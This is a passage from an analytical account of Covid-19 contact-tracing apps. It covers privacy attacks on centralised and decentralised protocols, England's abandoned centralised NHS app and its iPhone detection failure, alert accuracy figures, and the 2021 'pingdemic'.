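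Attackers can also identify infected people in a centralised system. An employer could install the app on a spare phone, switch it on only during a job interview, and wait to see whether it receives an alert. But attackers need a separate phone or account for each person they want to check. ROBERT makes this harder by disabling an account after its first alert, so 100 fake accounts can identify at most 100 infected people.

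Troncoso and colleagues replied in their final paper that the risk of users identifying patients is inherent in any app that tells people they have been near a case. They argued that it mostly affects people who share a routine, such as passengers on the same daily bus, because friends and family would tell each other anyway and strangers are hard to name. Identifying patients this way would probably break data protection law. They proposed two technical remedies, which were shorter-lived keys and running the matching inside a protected part of the phone that its owner cannot inspect.

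The DP-3T team was right that no design removes the risk of an attacker identifying infected people, but that argument understates how much easier the attack is against its own decentralised design. The team accepted that an attacker on a decentralised system does not need multiple accounts and can find out when each contact took place. The survey *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) similarly judged that DP-3T protects the person receiving an alert more than the infected person. The Google-Apple system closed the easiest route by hiding received codes from both the app and the phone's owner, but someone with a separate receiver could still collect them.

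*SwissCovid* (2020), a critique of the official security review of Switzerland's national app, reports that Swiss officials considered such attacks unlikely because the attacker had to be physically close to the target. This is weak reassurance because one attack the critique covers uses rogue apps, or rogue code inside other apps, and an app already installed on many phones is close to many people.

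Vaudenay also argued that the weakness could reduce the number of people who report a positive test. For people who worry about privacy, installing the app is riskier if it is centralised, because it exposes them to the state, but reporting a positive test is riskier if the app is decentralised, because it exposes them to anybody. He reasoned that someone who refuses the centralised app for fear of being identified would probably install the decentralised one and then not report. The argument assumes that users know about these attacks and weigh them up, which few are likely to do. It also doesn't account for users who never report but can still receive alerts and stay at home.

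Storing data on the phone carries a further risk, since an employer, a violent partner or the police could force someone to hand the phone over. Under DP-3T the phone can regenerate its own past codes for about two weeks, while a centralised app deletes each code after use. In Vaudenay's example, a Bluetooth sensor records a burglar's code and the police search suspects' phones for a match. He argues from this that decentralised users are in more danger, but the argument holds only if the central authority refuses to help the police. If it cooperated, the police could ask it to decode the burglar's code in a centralised system and would not need to search any phones.

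### Setting off false alerts

Both designs allow someone to trigger alerts deliberately. In the crudest method, a person who expects to test positive ties their phone to a dog and lets it run through a crowd. Vaudenay attributes this example to the security researcher Ross Anderson.

Attacks on a particular person work differently in the two designs. In a centralised system, an attacker who tests positive can add a victim's code to the log before uploading it, and the server then treats the victim as exposed. The attacker must have picked up that code once but doesn't have to broadcast anything. This does not work in DP-3T, because people upload the seeds for their own codes and cannot calculate anyone else's seed. Instead, the attacker has to collect codes from someone likely to test positive, perhaps in a hospital waiting room, and rebroadcast them near the victim. The basic version of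 DP-3T accepts a code only on the day it belongs to, and the version with shorter-lived keys accepts it only within a few hours.

Vaudenay thought decentralised systems were more exposed to false alerts at scale, because their public list of patients' codes would support a black market. A student who wanted to avoid an exam could buy codes collected at a hospital and broadcast them near the professor. Software could pay the supplier automatically once a code appeared on the list, which would prove that it came from a real patient. A centralised system offers no such proof, so a seller could pass off random numbers as codes. The scenario is speculative, and Vaudenay acknowledged that measures against rebroadcasting would remove this difference between the two designs.

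He concluded that neither design protected privacy adequately and that choosing between them was subjective. But his comparison suggests a way to choose. A breach of a central server could expose every user at once, including people who have never been infected, and users can do nothing about it except leave. The attacks on decentralised systems expose only people who test positive and agree to report it, and only to someone who had a receiver near them. For a voluntary app with millions of users, the attacks on decentralised systems are easier to contain.

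### The dispute of April 2020

On 1 April a group of European institutions announced PEPP-PT, the Pan-European Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing project, with more than 130 members in eight countries. The project was meant to include several protocols that national apps could adapt. *Contact Tracing*, an explainer from Vienna's technical university, TU Wien, reports that from the start some groups in the project backed the centralised design and others the decentralised one.

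DP-3T's members published their protocol within days and asked for criticism, while the centralised protocols remained unpublished. In mid-April the DP-3T partners resigned from PEPP-PT, and Scantamburlo and colleagues report that institutions including the Belgian university KU Leuven left over the lack of transparency. The remaining teams released the specification for ROBERT on 18 April and the one for NTK, a German centralised protocol, the next day. Vaudenay says they did so under pressure from DP-3T's supporters on social media, and accuses the DP-3T side of an "aggressive communication and lobbying campaign" that replaced scientific debate.

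According to DP-3T, more than 300 scientists from over 25 countries signed an open letter setting out four principles: apps should collect only the data they need, their workings should be public, their makers should choose the most private option available, and their use should be voluntary. The signatories wrote that designs that let someone reconstruct a map of people's contacts "should be rejected without further discussion". They named DP-3T and three other decentralised projects as examples that preserved privacy.

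Vaudenay objected that none of the four principles mentions decentralisation, and that published research had already found privacy flaws in the kind of system the letter endorsed. His objection to the endorsement was reasonable, since his own critique of DP-3T had by then been public for well over a week. But the letter's third principle does favour decentralisation if, like the signatories, one thinks a government database is the greater danger.

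Experts in France also disagreed with each other. *Le traçage anonyme, dangereux oxymore* ("Anonymous tracing, a dangerous oxymoron"; Bonnetain, Canteaut et al., 2020) describes 15 simple ways to abuse a tracing app of any design. The 14 researchers who wrote it included Vaudenay and several people from Inria, the institute behind ROBERT. Three days later, CNIL, the French data protection regulator, accepted ROBERT's approach in its opinion on the planned app.

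Germany's government had backed the centralised design but switched in late April, and its Corona-Warn-App ran on the Google-Apple system. It switched partly for privacy and partly because Google and Apple supported only the decentralised design, which made a centralised app hard to run well on their phones. Most of Europe also chose the decentralised design. France saw the matter as one of national sovereignty and released its app, StopCovid, on the centralised ROBERT protocol in June, the same month England abandoned its own centralised app. France's choice also kept it out of the European gateway that decentralised apps in 14 EU countries later used to exchange infected users' keys.

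Some designs fell in between. Vaudenay pointed out that an app can upload either the codes it sent or the codes it received, and that the server can be open to everyone or closed. Researchers had studied only two of these four combinations in depth. In DESIRE, which a French-led team proposed in May, each pair of phones creates a shared secret code for their encounter, and a server matches the codes without being able to tell whose they are. Troncoso and colleagues accepted that this would hide the map if its anonymous network worked, but thought the network would be difficult to build. By then most governments had already chosen a design.

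### Statistics without contact records

Decentralised apps could still produce some of the data that supporters of a central server wanted. In 2021 Google and Apple added an optional statistics function for American health departments, based on a technique called secret sharing. Suppose Tom's phone reports 1 if it has displayed an alert and 0 if not. To report 1, it picks a random number, say 417, then sends 417 to one server and −416 to another, run by a different organisation. Each server adds up the numbers from all phones. The sum of the two totals is the number of phones that displayed an alert, but neither operator can tell what Tom's phone reported unless the two pool their records.

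The second NHS app used a simpler method, in which each phone regularly sent the health authority a report without the user's name. Each phone stores both its user's alerts and any positive test the user enters, so these reports can show whether an alerted user later turned out to be infected. They made possible Fraser's estimate that about 6% of alerted users were infected. Oxford researchers later used similar reports to measure how the risk of infection rose with the length and closeness of an encounter. An authority could therefore learn how to set a threshold without a record of who met whom, but only after the app had been running for some time.

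These reports could not connect one phone to another, so they did not show who had infected whom, or whether 20 alerts came from one party or 20 separate encounters. If Tom thought his alert was a mistake, no official could look up the encounter behind it.

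## Why did England abandon its first app?

England began with a centralised app because officials wanted contact records that a decentralised app would not give them. They cancelled it on 18 June 2020, about six weeks into a public pilot on the Isle of Wight, after field trials showed that it detected hardly any contacts on iPhones. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since published the internal briefing that led to the cancellation, along with witness statements from two of the officials who sent it.

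### From proposal to pilot

The Oxford group proposed an app on 7 March, at a meeting Matthew Gould chaired. According to a record quoted in *Witness Statement of Matthew Gould*, the app would analyse location and proximity, warn people who had been exposed, and create "a dataset for potential research and analysis". Two days later Gould and Anthony Finkelstein, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security, sent the health secretary, Matt Hancock, a plan for finding out quickly whether this could work.

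The project's board first met on 17 March. Its members soon chose Bluetooth over satellite positioning, which was less accurate and which, according to a paper for the meeting, only authoritarian countries were using, to enforce isolation. The paper gave the app two purposes: to advise people on isolating, and to produce data for NHS planners and epidemiologists. A paper for Hancock three days later listed four:

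- Stop or flatten the epidemic by lowering R.
- Control the flow of patients into hospitals.
- Help people to return to normal life sooner.
- Gather data for NHS and other leaders.

A central server suited the last of these best because it would have given the government an anonymised map of how the virus was spreading. Gould still thinks this would have had "enormous value" for judging the effect of policy changes. NHSX did not have the staff to build such a complex system, so it hired a consultancy, VMware Pivotal Labs, with support from Zühlke Engineering.

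On 10 April Google and Apple told NHSX about their own system, which they would open only to health authorities whose apps were decentralised and did not track location. NHSX carried on with its centralised app. On 6 May, with the pilot under way, it set up a small team to build a second version on the Google-Apple system. Apple gave that team access on 9 May, before the system was publicly available. By the end of May NHSX was testing working prototypes of both.

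### What the Isle of Wight pilot tested

NHSX chose the island because it has clear boundaries, a population of manageable size and a single NHS trust running all its health services. The launch was staged, which may be why officials have dated it to both 4 and 5 May. TransportXtra, a British transport magazine, reported that NHS and council staff would get a download link on Tuesday 5 May and other residents that Thursday.

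People installed the app readily. Ten days after all residents were invited to download it, Downing Street counted about 60,000 downloads on an island of 140,000 people, or roughly 43%. The BBC's *Coronavirus* report on the pilot so far called this "not a bad result" for an older population with fewer smartphones than average, but cautioned that the count might be too high. In *Witness Statement of Simon Thompson* (2025), the technology executive who took over as the app's managing director on 3 June lists among the findings from the first app that 84% strongly supported extending it to the rest of the UK.

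None of this could show whether the app detected contacts. Gould told the Inquiry that the pilot was never a technical test. He said its purpose was to see how the app worked in use, and that tests in controlled conditions had established that it did work. Yet by the same account, one measure of the pilot's success was how effectively the app detected contacts. The pilot was a poor way to measure that, because nobody had a true list of whom each islander had been near. Users couldn't judge it either, because an iPhone that had recorded nobody all week would have looked the same as one whose owner had met nobody infected.

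Testers in the field trials could count the encounters each phone missed because they knew which phones had been together and for how long.

### The briefing of 15 June

Gould, Thompson and Mark Bailie, a senior official at the national testing and tracing service, NHS Test and Trace, reported the results in a five-page briefing to Hancock and to Dido Harding, who ran the service. The results below are for the latest build of the centralised app, which they called V2, so they may not match the performance of the version islanders had installed in May.

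| | Centralised app (V2) | Google-Apple version |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts detected on Android phones | 69% | 99% |
| Contacts detected on iPhones | 4% | 99% |
| Distance | Average error of about 3.3 m, or 0.5 m with a new algorithm on simulated data | No estimate of distance, only a score based on signal loss |
| Duration | Checked every 15 to 40 seconds; results varied widely and tended to be too short | Checked about every 3 minutes; results were more consistent but usually too long |
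| Expected to be ready | Early July | Mid-August |

On iPhones, V2 broadcast its own codes but did not receive codes from other phones. Officials did not explain why, but Apple restricts what an ordinary app can do over Bluetooth while it is off the screen, which is most of the day for a phone in a pocket. The Google-Apple system was not subject to these restrictions because it was part of the phone's operating system. The NHSX developers could not change that operating system, and their attempts to fix the problem had failed. They were more hopeful about Android, where they expected to gain about five percentage points by fixing problems on Huawei phones.

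If Maya had an iPhone and tested positive, the log it uploaded would be almost empty, so the server would find nobody to warn, whatever phone Tom had. If Tom had an Android phone and tested positive instead, his log would probably contain Maya's codes, and the server could warn her. iPhone owners could therefore get alerts but could hardly ever cause one. With the same fault in a decentralised app, where each phone checks its own log, iPhone owners could have warned others but would seldom have received a warning.

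Under the Oxford formula, an app with 60% uptake can cover at most 36% of encounters. If half of the users had iPhones, V2 would detect a little over a third of those encounters, or about 13% of all encounters, while the Google-Apple version would detect nearly all 36%.

The Google-Apple version also had faults. It did not try to measure distance, and officials knew that research from MIT and Trinity College Dublin had found its signal readings inaccurate and inconsistent. It rounded durations up to the next five minutes. The trial encounters lasted 12 or 13 minutes, too short to count under the human tracers' 15-minute rule, but the phones typically logged them as 15 minutes and occasionally as 20 or 25. Applying the 15-minute rule to these logs would have sent people home after encounters that a human tracer would have ignored. V2 instead tended to miss contacts.

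V2's advantage in measuring distance was also less certain than it looked. Its error of 3.3 metres was larger than the two-metre distance it had to detect, and the improvement to half a metre came from running the Turing Institute's algorithm on simulated data, not from testing it on real phones.

The officials concluded that "neither approach is sufficiently precise to meet our minimum requirements". They gave no figures for those requirements, so readers cannot tell from the briefing whether the app released that September met them.

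### Why the Google-Apple version won

Officials had to choose between two unfinished apps and considered which one's fault they were more likely to fix. Repeated work on V2 had not fixed its failure to detect contacts. (The briefing reads "have been able to deliver improvements", but the argument makes sense only with a "not".) Google and Apple were open to including the Turing Institute's distance algorithm, either in the NHS app or in their own system. The officials recommended moving all work to the Google-Apple version, even though they expected it to take about six weeks longer. Hancock agreed on 18 June.

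Other countries' experience supported the officials. Germany, Ireland, Italy, Austria and Switzerland had chosen the Google-Apple system, while Singapore and Australia had both admitted that their centralised apps had trouble on iPhones. After some improvements, Australia was reporting detection rates of 25% to 50% on iPhones. The officials cautioned, however, that they had seen no performance data from any decentralised app in use, and they expected such apps to be hard to evaluate because the apps did not share users' data.

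The two witness statements differ on how much privacy mattered. Gould says the choice rested on accuracy in the field tests and that privacy was secondary. Thompson counts users' privacy as a key lesson of the first app. On 5 June the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had written to Gould about concerns that the team had not adequately addressed. One was that the app could not support certain rights, such as a person's right to request the data held about them. The briefing supports Gould's account, since its case rests on detection. But Google and Apple had made a decentralised design a condition of access, so Hancock could not get reliable detection on iPhones without giving up the central server.

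Even after the decision, some members of the original team claimed they had now solved the technical problems. Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, passed on their claim on 5 August. Thompson forwarded the email to Harding and kept the team working on the second app. By then, returning to V2 would have meant testing the fix and revisiting the ICO's concerns, and the replacement was due within weeks.

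### Public promises and internal knowledge

When the pilot began, TransportXtra reported that the government's test, track and trace programme, which included the app, would roll out nationally in mid-May. Most islanders could install the app only from 7 May, which left about a week to learn from them. On 17 May Hancock told Gould and Harding to prepare a scheme for people to sign up for the app before its general release. Four weeks later the briefing gave early July as the best estimate for V2, assuming a fix the team had not found.

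Neither the briefing nor the two statements give the date when the team discovered the iPhone fault, so they don't show whether ministers knew about it while making these plans. They show that the timetable was far too optimistic, but not that anyone was hiding a known failure in May.

The officials also drafted lines for the public announcement, and two of them were more favourable than the facts. The first claimed that parallel work on the Google-Apple version had started "as soon as they announced it". The companies made their announcement on 10 April, but the work began on 6 May, almost four weeks later. Gould later told the Inquiry, more accurately, that development started when NHSX received access. The second claimed that Apple had agreed to work on adding Britain's distance calculations to its system. Elsewhere in the same document, officials described the companies only as "open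 to collaboration". The stated aims of the communications plan were to protect public trust and "minimise negative backlash", although the officials also recommended openness about the trial findings.

### Did the testing work?

The drafted announcement defended the episode by saying that the team had deliberately not released an app that wasn't ready, and that other countries had found similar faults only after launching theirs. This defence is largely right. A national release in May or June would have given millions of iPhone owners an app that could hardly ever warn the people around them, and neither they nor the government could easily have noticed. NHSX also had a second version to switch to, because it had started work on one before it knew it would need it.

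The defence omits that both of the app's main problems had come up before the pilot began. The April open letter had opposed central databases, and technical trouble had helped persuade Germany to drop its centralised plan. Checking whether a locked iPhone receives codes takes a few phones and an afternoon, but NHSX offered the app to an island of 140,000 people first. Gould told the Inquiry that controlled tests had already established that the app worked. If so, either those tests did not reproduce how people carry iPhones or a later build introduced the fault, and his statement does not settle which.

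The first app caused only part of the second app's delay. NHSX could not have built on the Google-Apple system before May, because it did not yet have access. The avoidable loss was mainly the six weeks from 6 May to 18 June, when NHSX divided its effort between the two apps. Most of the wait came after 18 June. The second app missed its mid-August estimate and launched in England and Wales on 24 September, and Thompson attributes about two weeks of that delay to government approvals after the app was ready.

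Some of the work on V2 carried over to the second app, notably the Turing Institute's distance algorithm, which Thompson says reached an AUC of around 0.85 there. Thompson set up a "Fix It" team to keep improving the distance estimates and the use of data, and an "Approve It" team that covered ethics, accessibility, data protection and clinical safety and had the final say on releasing any feature. Before launch, the app team held a second public trial in Newham, a young and ethnically diverse London borough, because the Isle of Wight's population was too unlike the rest of the country.

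### Cost and lessons

Gould cites a figure of £35 million for spending on the app in 2020–21, from the National Audit Office, which audits public spending. He could not break the sum down. It includes money for building and running the second app, which launched halfway through that financial year, so it is not the cost of the abandoned app alone.

Gould drew two lessons for the Inquiry. The first was that leaders should be honest about timescales, because new technology nearly always takes longer than optimistic forecasts, and a crisis creates pressure to announce them. The mid-May rollout is an example. The second was that leaders should define a project before work starts and then shield developers from new requirements. Gould named no particular changes, but the papers show how the brief grew. The app had two purposes on 17 March and four within days. By late April the plan for the pilot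 combined the app's alerts with symptom reporting, orders for swab tests and new methods of manual tracing. By mid-June officials wanted to add personal measurements of risk and were calling the app "PPE in your pocket", a reference to the protective equipment that health workers wear.

These lessons are sensible, but they would not have repaired the iPhone fault. A team with a fixed brief and a generous deadline would still have needed to test early whether its app could receive codes on half the country's phones. Gould said that NHSX applied both lessons to the NHS Covid Pass, a certificate of vaccination or test results, and delivered it on time and to budget in 2021. That was an easier problem, because a certificate does not have to detect other phones.

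### The Inquiry's report

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), published on 19 November, covers testing, tracing and isolation across the UK from January 2020 to June 2022. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a news summary of the findings, reports that the Inquiry found the country badly unprepared and its system costly. It also mentions that digitally excluded people had difficulty using the apps available from September 2020. That criticism applies to the replacement app, since the first was never released nationally. Gould had accepted in his evidence that any smartphone app excludes people without smartphones, and pointed to manual tracing as the fallback.

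The Inquiry also made nine recommendations, including better data collection and a single test, trace and isolate system for the whole UK. The Association of Directors of Public Health (ADPH, 2026) welcomed the plan for a single system and agreed that data collection and evaluation had fallen short in the pandemic. The centralised app would have supplied some national data on the spread of the virus, which NHSX gave up when it switched. The replacement covered only England and Wales. Scotland built its own app, and Northern Ireland chose a separate one that suited its land border with the Republic of Ireland.

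## How many of the alerts were wrong?

The second NHS app sent about 1.7 million alerts between its launch in September 2020 and the end of that year, and about 6% of the people who received one later reported a positive test. Whether the other 94% of alerts were wrong depends on what "wrong" means. In the public argument about the app, people used "false positive" for any of these situations:

- Tom had never been close to Maya. Their phones had picked up each other's signals through a wall or from different parts of a tram.
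- Tom had sat beside Maya for half an hour but did not catch the virus.
- Tom's phone displayed a message about a possible exposure that did not require him to do anything.

Better distance estimates would prevent only the alerts sent through walls or along trams. Developers could remove the needless messages without measuring anything better.

Even careful writers confused these meanings. Amy Robinson and James Waldo, in the Belfer Center's *Technical Difficulties of Contact Tracing* (2021), define a false positive as an alert sent when there was no exposure. Their example is a wave of mysterious messages in England and Wales in October 2020, but those messages usually followed an encounter that the phone had recorded.

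### The phantom messages

In the app's first weeks, the Google-Apple system showed its own notification whenever the app checked an encounter with an infected user, whatever the risk score. According to LBC's *Covid-19 app updated after confusion around 'phantom alert'* (2020), the notification read in part, "Someone you were near reported having Covid-19." It vanished when the user tapped it, and the app showed nothing further. If the score was below the threshold, the app sent no alert, leaving the user with an unexplained warning.

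HuffPost UK's *NHS Coronavirus App Forced To Upgrade After 'Covid-19 Exposure' Glitch* quotes a user who got the message at 6.30 in the morning, on the way to work with nobody nearby, and concluded after looking online that it was a bug. The message referred to an encounter on an earlier day, so being alone when it arrived was not evidence of a bug, but the user had no way to know that. The NHS website mentioned the problem, but the "Common Questions" section inside the app offered no reassurance.

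On 13 October the app began sending a second message telling these users that they did not need to act. The update of 29 October stopped the phantom messages, as the government's Healthtech Blog explained. The phantom messages are not among the 1.7 million alerts, because researchers counted alerts from the requests that each app sent to an NHS server before alerting its user.

### Alerts without a close contact

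Nobody knows how many alerts followed an encounter that was not close, because there was no record of the true distances, which the app was built to estimate. Controlled tests like those on the Dublin tram and bus show that Bluetooth could get distances badly wrong, but not how often this happened across a country. Robinson and Waldo cite a study in which signal strength was wrong about half the time about whether two people had come within 1.5 metres of each other, even after ten minutes together. They also point out that signals pass easily through the light partition walls between offices but less easily through the masonry between homes, so colleagues in neighbouring rooms were more likely to trigger alerts than neighbours in adjacent houses.

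Wrong alerts are also hard to count because the app did not apply the human tracers' definition of a close contact exactly. *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2023) expresses the app's score on a scale where 15 minutes at two metres from a person of standard infectiousness counts as 1. From April 2021 to February 2022, the app sent an alert when any half-hour window scored more than 1.11, which took about 17 minutes at two metres from such a person. At one metre from someone near the start of their symptoms, closeness multiplied the score by 4 and infectiousness multiplied it by 2.5, so it rose ten times as fast. Less than two minutes could then trigger an alert, if the phones happened to be listening for each other's signals during that time.

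A human tracer using the 15-minute rule would have called that two-minute alert a mistake, although the app worked as its designers intended. So even with perfect distance measurements, the number of alerts counted as mistakes would depend on whose definition of contact one used.

### Alerts without an infection

The 6% figure comes from *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021). About 560,000 app users tested positive between the launch and the end of December, and 72% of them agreed to warn their contacts. According to the final version of the paper, each user who agreed set off 4.2 alerts on average.

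Measuring how many alerted people had caught the virus was harder. Nothing linked a phone's anonymous report on one day to its report on the next, so the researchers could not follow anyone from alert to test. They could count each day's alerts and each day's positive results from recently alerted users. If phones displayed 10,000 alerts and 600 recently alerted users reported a positive result every day for weeks, the share would be 6%. In a growing epidemic, today's positive results come from the smaller number of alerts sent some days earlier, so the researchers also modelled the delay between alert and result. The share that best fitted the daily counts was 6.02%, and varying their assumptions gave a range of roughly 5% to 7%.

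The data came from iPhones in December and January, after the app's threshold had fallen sharply, so applying the 6% to October's alerts is an extrapolation. Several of the researchers had built or advised on the app, and the health department funded part of their work.

Human tracers did about as well. In the same two months, 6.9% of the close contacts they traced turned out to be infected, so the 94% mostly reflects how rarely the virus passed between close contacts.

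Of every 1,000 people alerted, about 60 tested positive and 940 were asked to isolate without a known infection. If all 940 had stayed at home for ten days, the rule in 2021, they would have spent 9,400 person-days in isolation, or about 157 for each person who tested positive. Under the 14-day rule in force when the app launched, the total would have been 13,160. These are upper limits, because many people did not isolate fully.

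### Why 6% is too low

A contact counted towards the 6% only if they tested positive and entered the result in the app during their isolation or the two weeks after it. People without symptoms could not get a free laboratory test in England until spring 2021, even if the app had alerted them. Others tested positive but did not enter the result, or had already deleted the app.

*Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) reports that a national infection survey suggested there were 1.5 to 3 times as many infections as reported cases during the app's first year. The table applies those ratios to the 1,000 alerted people, which gives only a rough guide because alerted people may have been more willing than others to get tested.

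| Assumption | Infected | Not infected | Days in isolation for uninfected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported positive tests only | 60 | 940 | 9,400 |
| 1.5 infections for each reported case | 90 | 910 | 9,100 |
| 3 infections for each reported case | 180 | 820 | 8,200 |

Even on the highest of these assumptions, more than four in five alerts went to people who had not caught the virus.

Some alerted people caught the virus somewhere else and would have tested positive anyway, which biases the 6% in the other direction. The 6% includes more of these people when the virus is more common.

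### How the share moved

The usefulness of an alert depends on prevalence, the proportion of people currently infected. Suppose that an encounter carries a 5% chance of infection and that 0.2% of the population has the virus. An alerted person then has about a 5.2% chance of being infected, 26 times the average. If prevalence rises to 2.5%, the same encounter gives about a 7.5% chance, only three times the average. A larger share of the same app's alerts then go to infected people, but each alert does less to distinguish high-risk people from everyone else.

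Those numbers are invented, but the real ones followed a similar pattern. Kendall and colleagues found that in May 2021, when the virus was scarce, alerted users were 26 times as likely to report a positive test as a random adult was to test positive. The ratio fell that summer as cases climbed, but never dropped below 2 in the app's first year. Vaccination lowered the share of alerted users who reported a positive test, and Fraser's team found that this share declined through the first half of 2021. Changes in testing policy make comparisons over time difficult. From late April 2021, for example, the app advised alerted users to book a test, which would have uncovered infections that previously went unrecorded.

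The threshold also matters. On 29 October 2020 the app team lowered it from 900 to 120, on the scale the app then used, and improved the distance estimates in the same update. The government's announcement, *NHS COVID-19 app updates across England and Wales*, said the update would send fewer alerts to low-risk contacts and tell more people to isolate. After the update, the number of alerts per index case rose 2.9-fold.

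The extra alerts would have done little good if they had mostly gone to people at little risk. When Wymant and colleagues compared neighbouring areas with different uptake, the app's apparent effect on cases grew about 2.4 times after the update, which would make each additional alert roughly three-quarters as useful as an earlier one. But their estimate for the first month had a very wide margin of error, so we can say only that the lower threshold did not obviously send people large numbers of worthless alerts.

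### Seven million contacts

Better evidence came from a second stream of data, which was fully running by April 2021. When a phone displayed an alert, it sent the NHS an anonymous packet for each window of up to 30 minutes that scored above the threshold, giving the date, duration and estimated closeness. If the user reported a positive test within 14 days of the exposure, the phone sent the same packets again with a marker attached. This let researchers see which kinds of encounter came before an infection.

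The packets carried no user number, so it was hard to tell which ones came from the same person. Ferretti and colleagues kept only those whose combination of phone model, software version and postcode district belonged to a single alerted user that day. This left about 60% of the packets, covering 7 million alerted contacts, 23 million hours of exposure and 240,000 positive tests from April 2021 to February 2022.

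The chance of a reported infection rose by about 1.1 percentage points per hour of exposure for the first few hours, then more slowly, and was still rising after several days. Duration predicted infection better than closeness did. The app's score also worked well. The estimated risk from a half-hour window rose almost exactly in proportion to the score, by 0.3 percentage points per unit, which would not have happened if the Bluetooth readings had been mostly noise.

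The same result shows that an encounter at the official limit, fifteen minutes at two metres from someone of standard infectiousness, led to a reported infection only about once in 330 times. If unreported infections were counted, the risk would still be about one in 100.

Most alerts came from encounters not much longer than that. The median exposure lasted 40 minutes, but among people who appeared to have caught the virus from the encounter the median was six hours. Ferretti and colleagues sorted the contacts by pattern of exposure:

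| Type of contact | Share of contacts | Share of transmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Household (at least 8 hours in one day) | 6% | 41% |
| Repeated over several days, outside the household | 14% | 24% |
| All others | 80% | about 35% |

A threshold of one hour would have removed more than half of the alerts and kept 82% of the transmissions that the app detected. All the lost transmissions would have been between people who did not live together. By these figures, the app would have missed about three in ten of the detected transmissions in that group. An app adds most outside the household, because people usually know when someone they live with is ill.

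The study has other limits. It covers only contacts who scored above the threshold, so it cannot show what a lower threshold would have caught. The app had no data on whether people had met indoors or were immune. People who learn that someone at home has the virus are also more likely to take a test, which would exaggerate the risk of long exposures compared with short ones.

### What a graded response could have saved

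The second NHS app gave the same instruction to someone who had spent 20 minutes in a café with an infected person and someone who had spent a weekend with them. The Oxford group had suggested in March 2020 that people with lower-risk contacts get a milder "amber" warning, and Germany's app issued such warnings.

Ferretti and colleagues used their data to estimate how much this would have helped in an illustrative case. In the best version they found, contacts with exposures of middling length would have taken a laboratory test before deciding whether to isolate. This would have cut social and economic costs by 30–50% while preventing about as many infections, or it could have prevented 30–50% more transmission at the same cost. Fraser estimated that about 40% of days in quarantine could have been avoided, which is 4,000 of the 10,000 days for 1,000 alerted people isolating for ten days each.

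Officials could not have known the best cut-offs in September 2020 because the data did not exist. Fraser argues that the analysis would have taken weeks if the system had been ready beforehand. A cruder version was possible without that data, since both the app and human tracers already recorded exposure time.

### The "pingdemic"

The number of alerts became a national issue in summer 2021, when England was lifting its last restrictions, the more infectious Delta variant was spreading, and people were watching a European football tournament in pubs and living rooms. The Independent reported that the app sent 520,194 alerts in the week to 7 July and 618,903 in the week to 14 July. The next week's total was a record 689,313. The press called the alerts "pings" and the episode the "pingdemic".

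The Spectator's *Isolation stats delayed as statisticians forced to isolate* (2021) reported that Nissan had sent home more than 900 workers from its Sunderland car factory, over 10% of the workforce, and that staff absences had closed London's Metropolitan Line for a weekend. The National's *PMI data* (2021) reported that an index of business activity had fallen from 62.2 in June to 57.7 in July, with firms blaming staff absences. Any figure above 50 means growth, so the economy was still growing, but more slowly.

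The app did not cause all of these absences. The app and human tracers together sent more than 1.5 million requests to isolate in the peak week, and the tracers sent more than half of them. The tracers' requests were also legally binding, while the app's were only advice. Many other absentees had the virus themselves.

Polls suggested that many users were abandoning the app. YouGov's *A third of those with the NHS COVID-19 app have also avoided checking in* found that 10% of online Britons had deleted it, while Savanta's *NHS Covid-19 app polling* (2021) put the figure at 19%, and at 34% among people aged 18 to 34. The Mirror's *Scientist behind NHS Covid app begs people not to delete it* reported that one in five users had turned off contact tracing.

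The app's own counts show a slower decline. BBC News' *NHS Covid-19 app pings rise by over 70,000 to new record* found "no sign yet of mass deletions" at the end of July. Kendall and colleagues report that the number of phones with contact tracing switched on had fallen 24% by late September, from a peak of 13.9 million to 10.6 million. Besides annoyance, a possible reason is that on 19 July venues in England stopped having to display the codes that visitors scanned to check in, which had been a reason to keep the app.

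### Too sensitive, or a large wave?

That July, BBC News' *NHS Covid app* reported that ministers had suggested the app was sending too many alerts and its sensitivity might need adjusting, while its developers insisted it was working as designed.

The figures support the developers' view that the app was working. The Office for National Statistics' *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Infection Survey, UK* (2021) estimated, independently of the app, that one person in 75 in England had the virus in the week to 17 July. People were also meeting far more often. Fraser's team estimated that, if everyone had used the app, each infected person would have set off about ten alerts during the winter lockdown and about 30 by the start of June. The alert threshold had not changed since at least April. In the record week, alerts rose by 11% while positive results entered in the app rose by 25%, so there were fewer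 alerts per positive result than the week before. Kendall and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the app's accuracy that summer to the rise in cases.

Ministers still had a point, because an instruction to stay at home for ten days was harder to justify for a vaccinated person with a 3% or 4% chance of infection. The app's threshold dated from a winter when hardly anyone was vaccinated, and its score did not account for vaccination. In the Oxford data from April 2021 onwards, 3.4% of alerted people reported a positive test, compared with 6% in 2020.

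Fraser says that the app "performed as designed" and that infections soon fell partly because so many people had isolated. He also thinks quarantine had stopped being proportionate by spring 2021 and that regular testing should have replaced it. On this view, the fault lay in the instruction to isolate, which ministers could have changed without altering the software that detected contacts. They had already let some key workers, such as those in food distribution, take daily tests instead of isolating.

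The government kept the threshold the same, but from 2 August it shortened how far back the app looked when someone tested positive without symptoms, from five days before the test to two. If Maya felt well and tested positive on a Friday, the app would no longer alert people she had met on the Monday. *NHS COVID-19 app updated to notify fewer contacts to isolate*, the official announcement, said the app would still alert just as many high-risk contacts, because Maya was unlikely to have been near her most infectious on the Monday. It included no estimate of how many infected contacts the app would now miss. From 16 August, fully vaccinated contacts in England no longer had to isolate and were advised to take a laboratory test instead.

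## How did faults go unnoticed after release?

Many people complained in 2021 about alerts they thought were unnecessary, but people whose app had failed to warn them didn't know there was anything to complain about. Even a working app displayed nothing most of the time. The second NHS app had sent about 1.7 million alerts by the end of 2020, when more than 13 million phones had it installed, so roughly seven users in eight had never received one, and an app that could not send alerts would have looked the same to them.

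Japan, Britain and Australia all released apps in 2020 that failed to warn people in this way.

### Japan's COCOA

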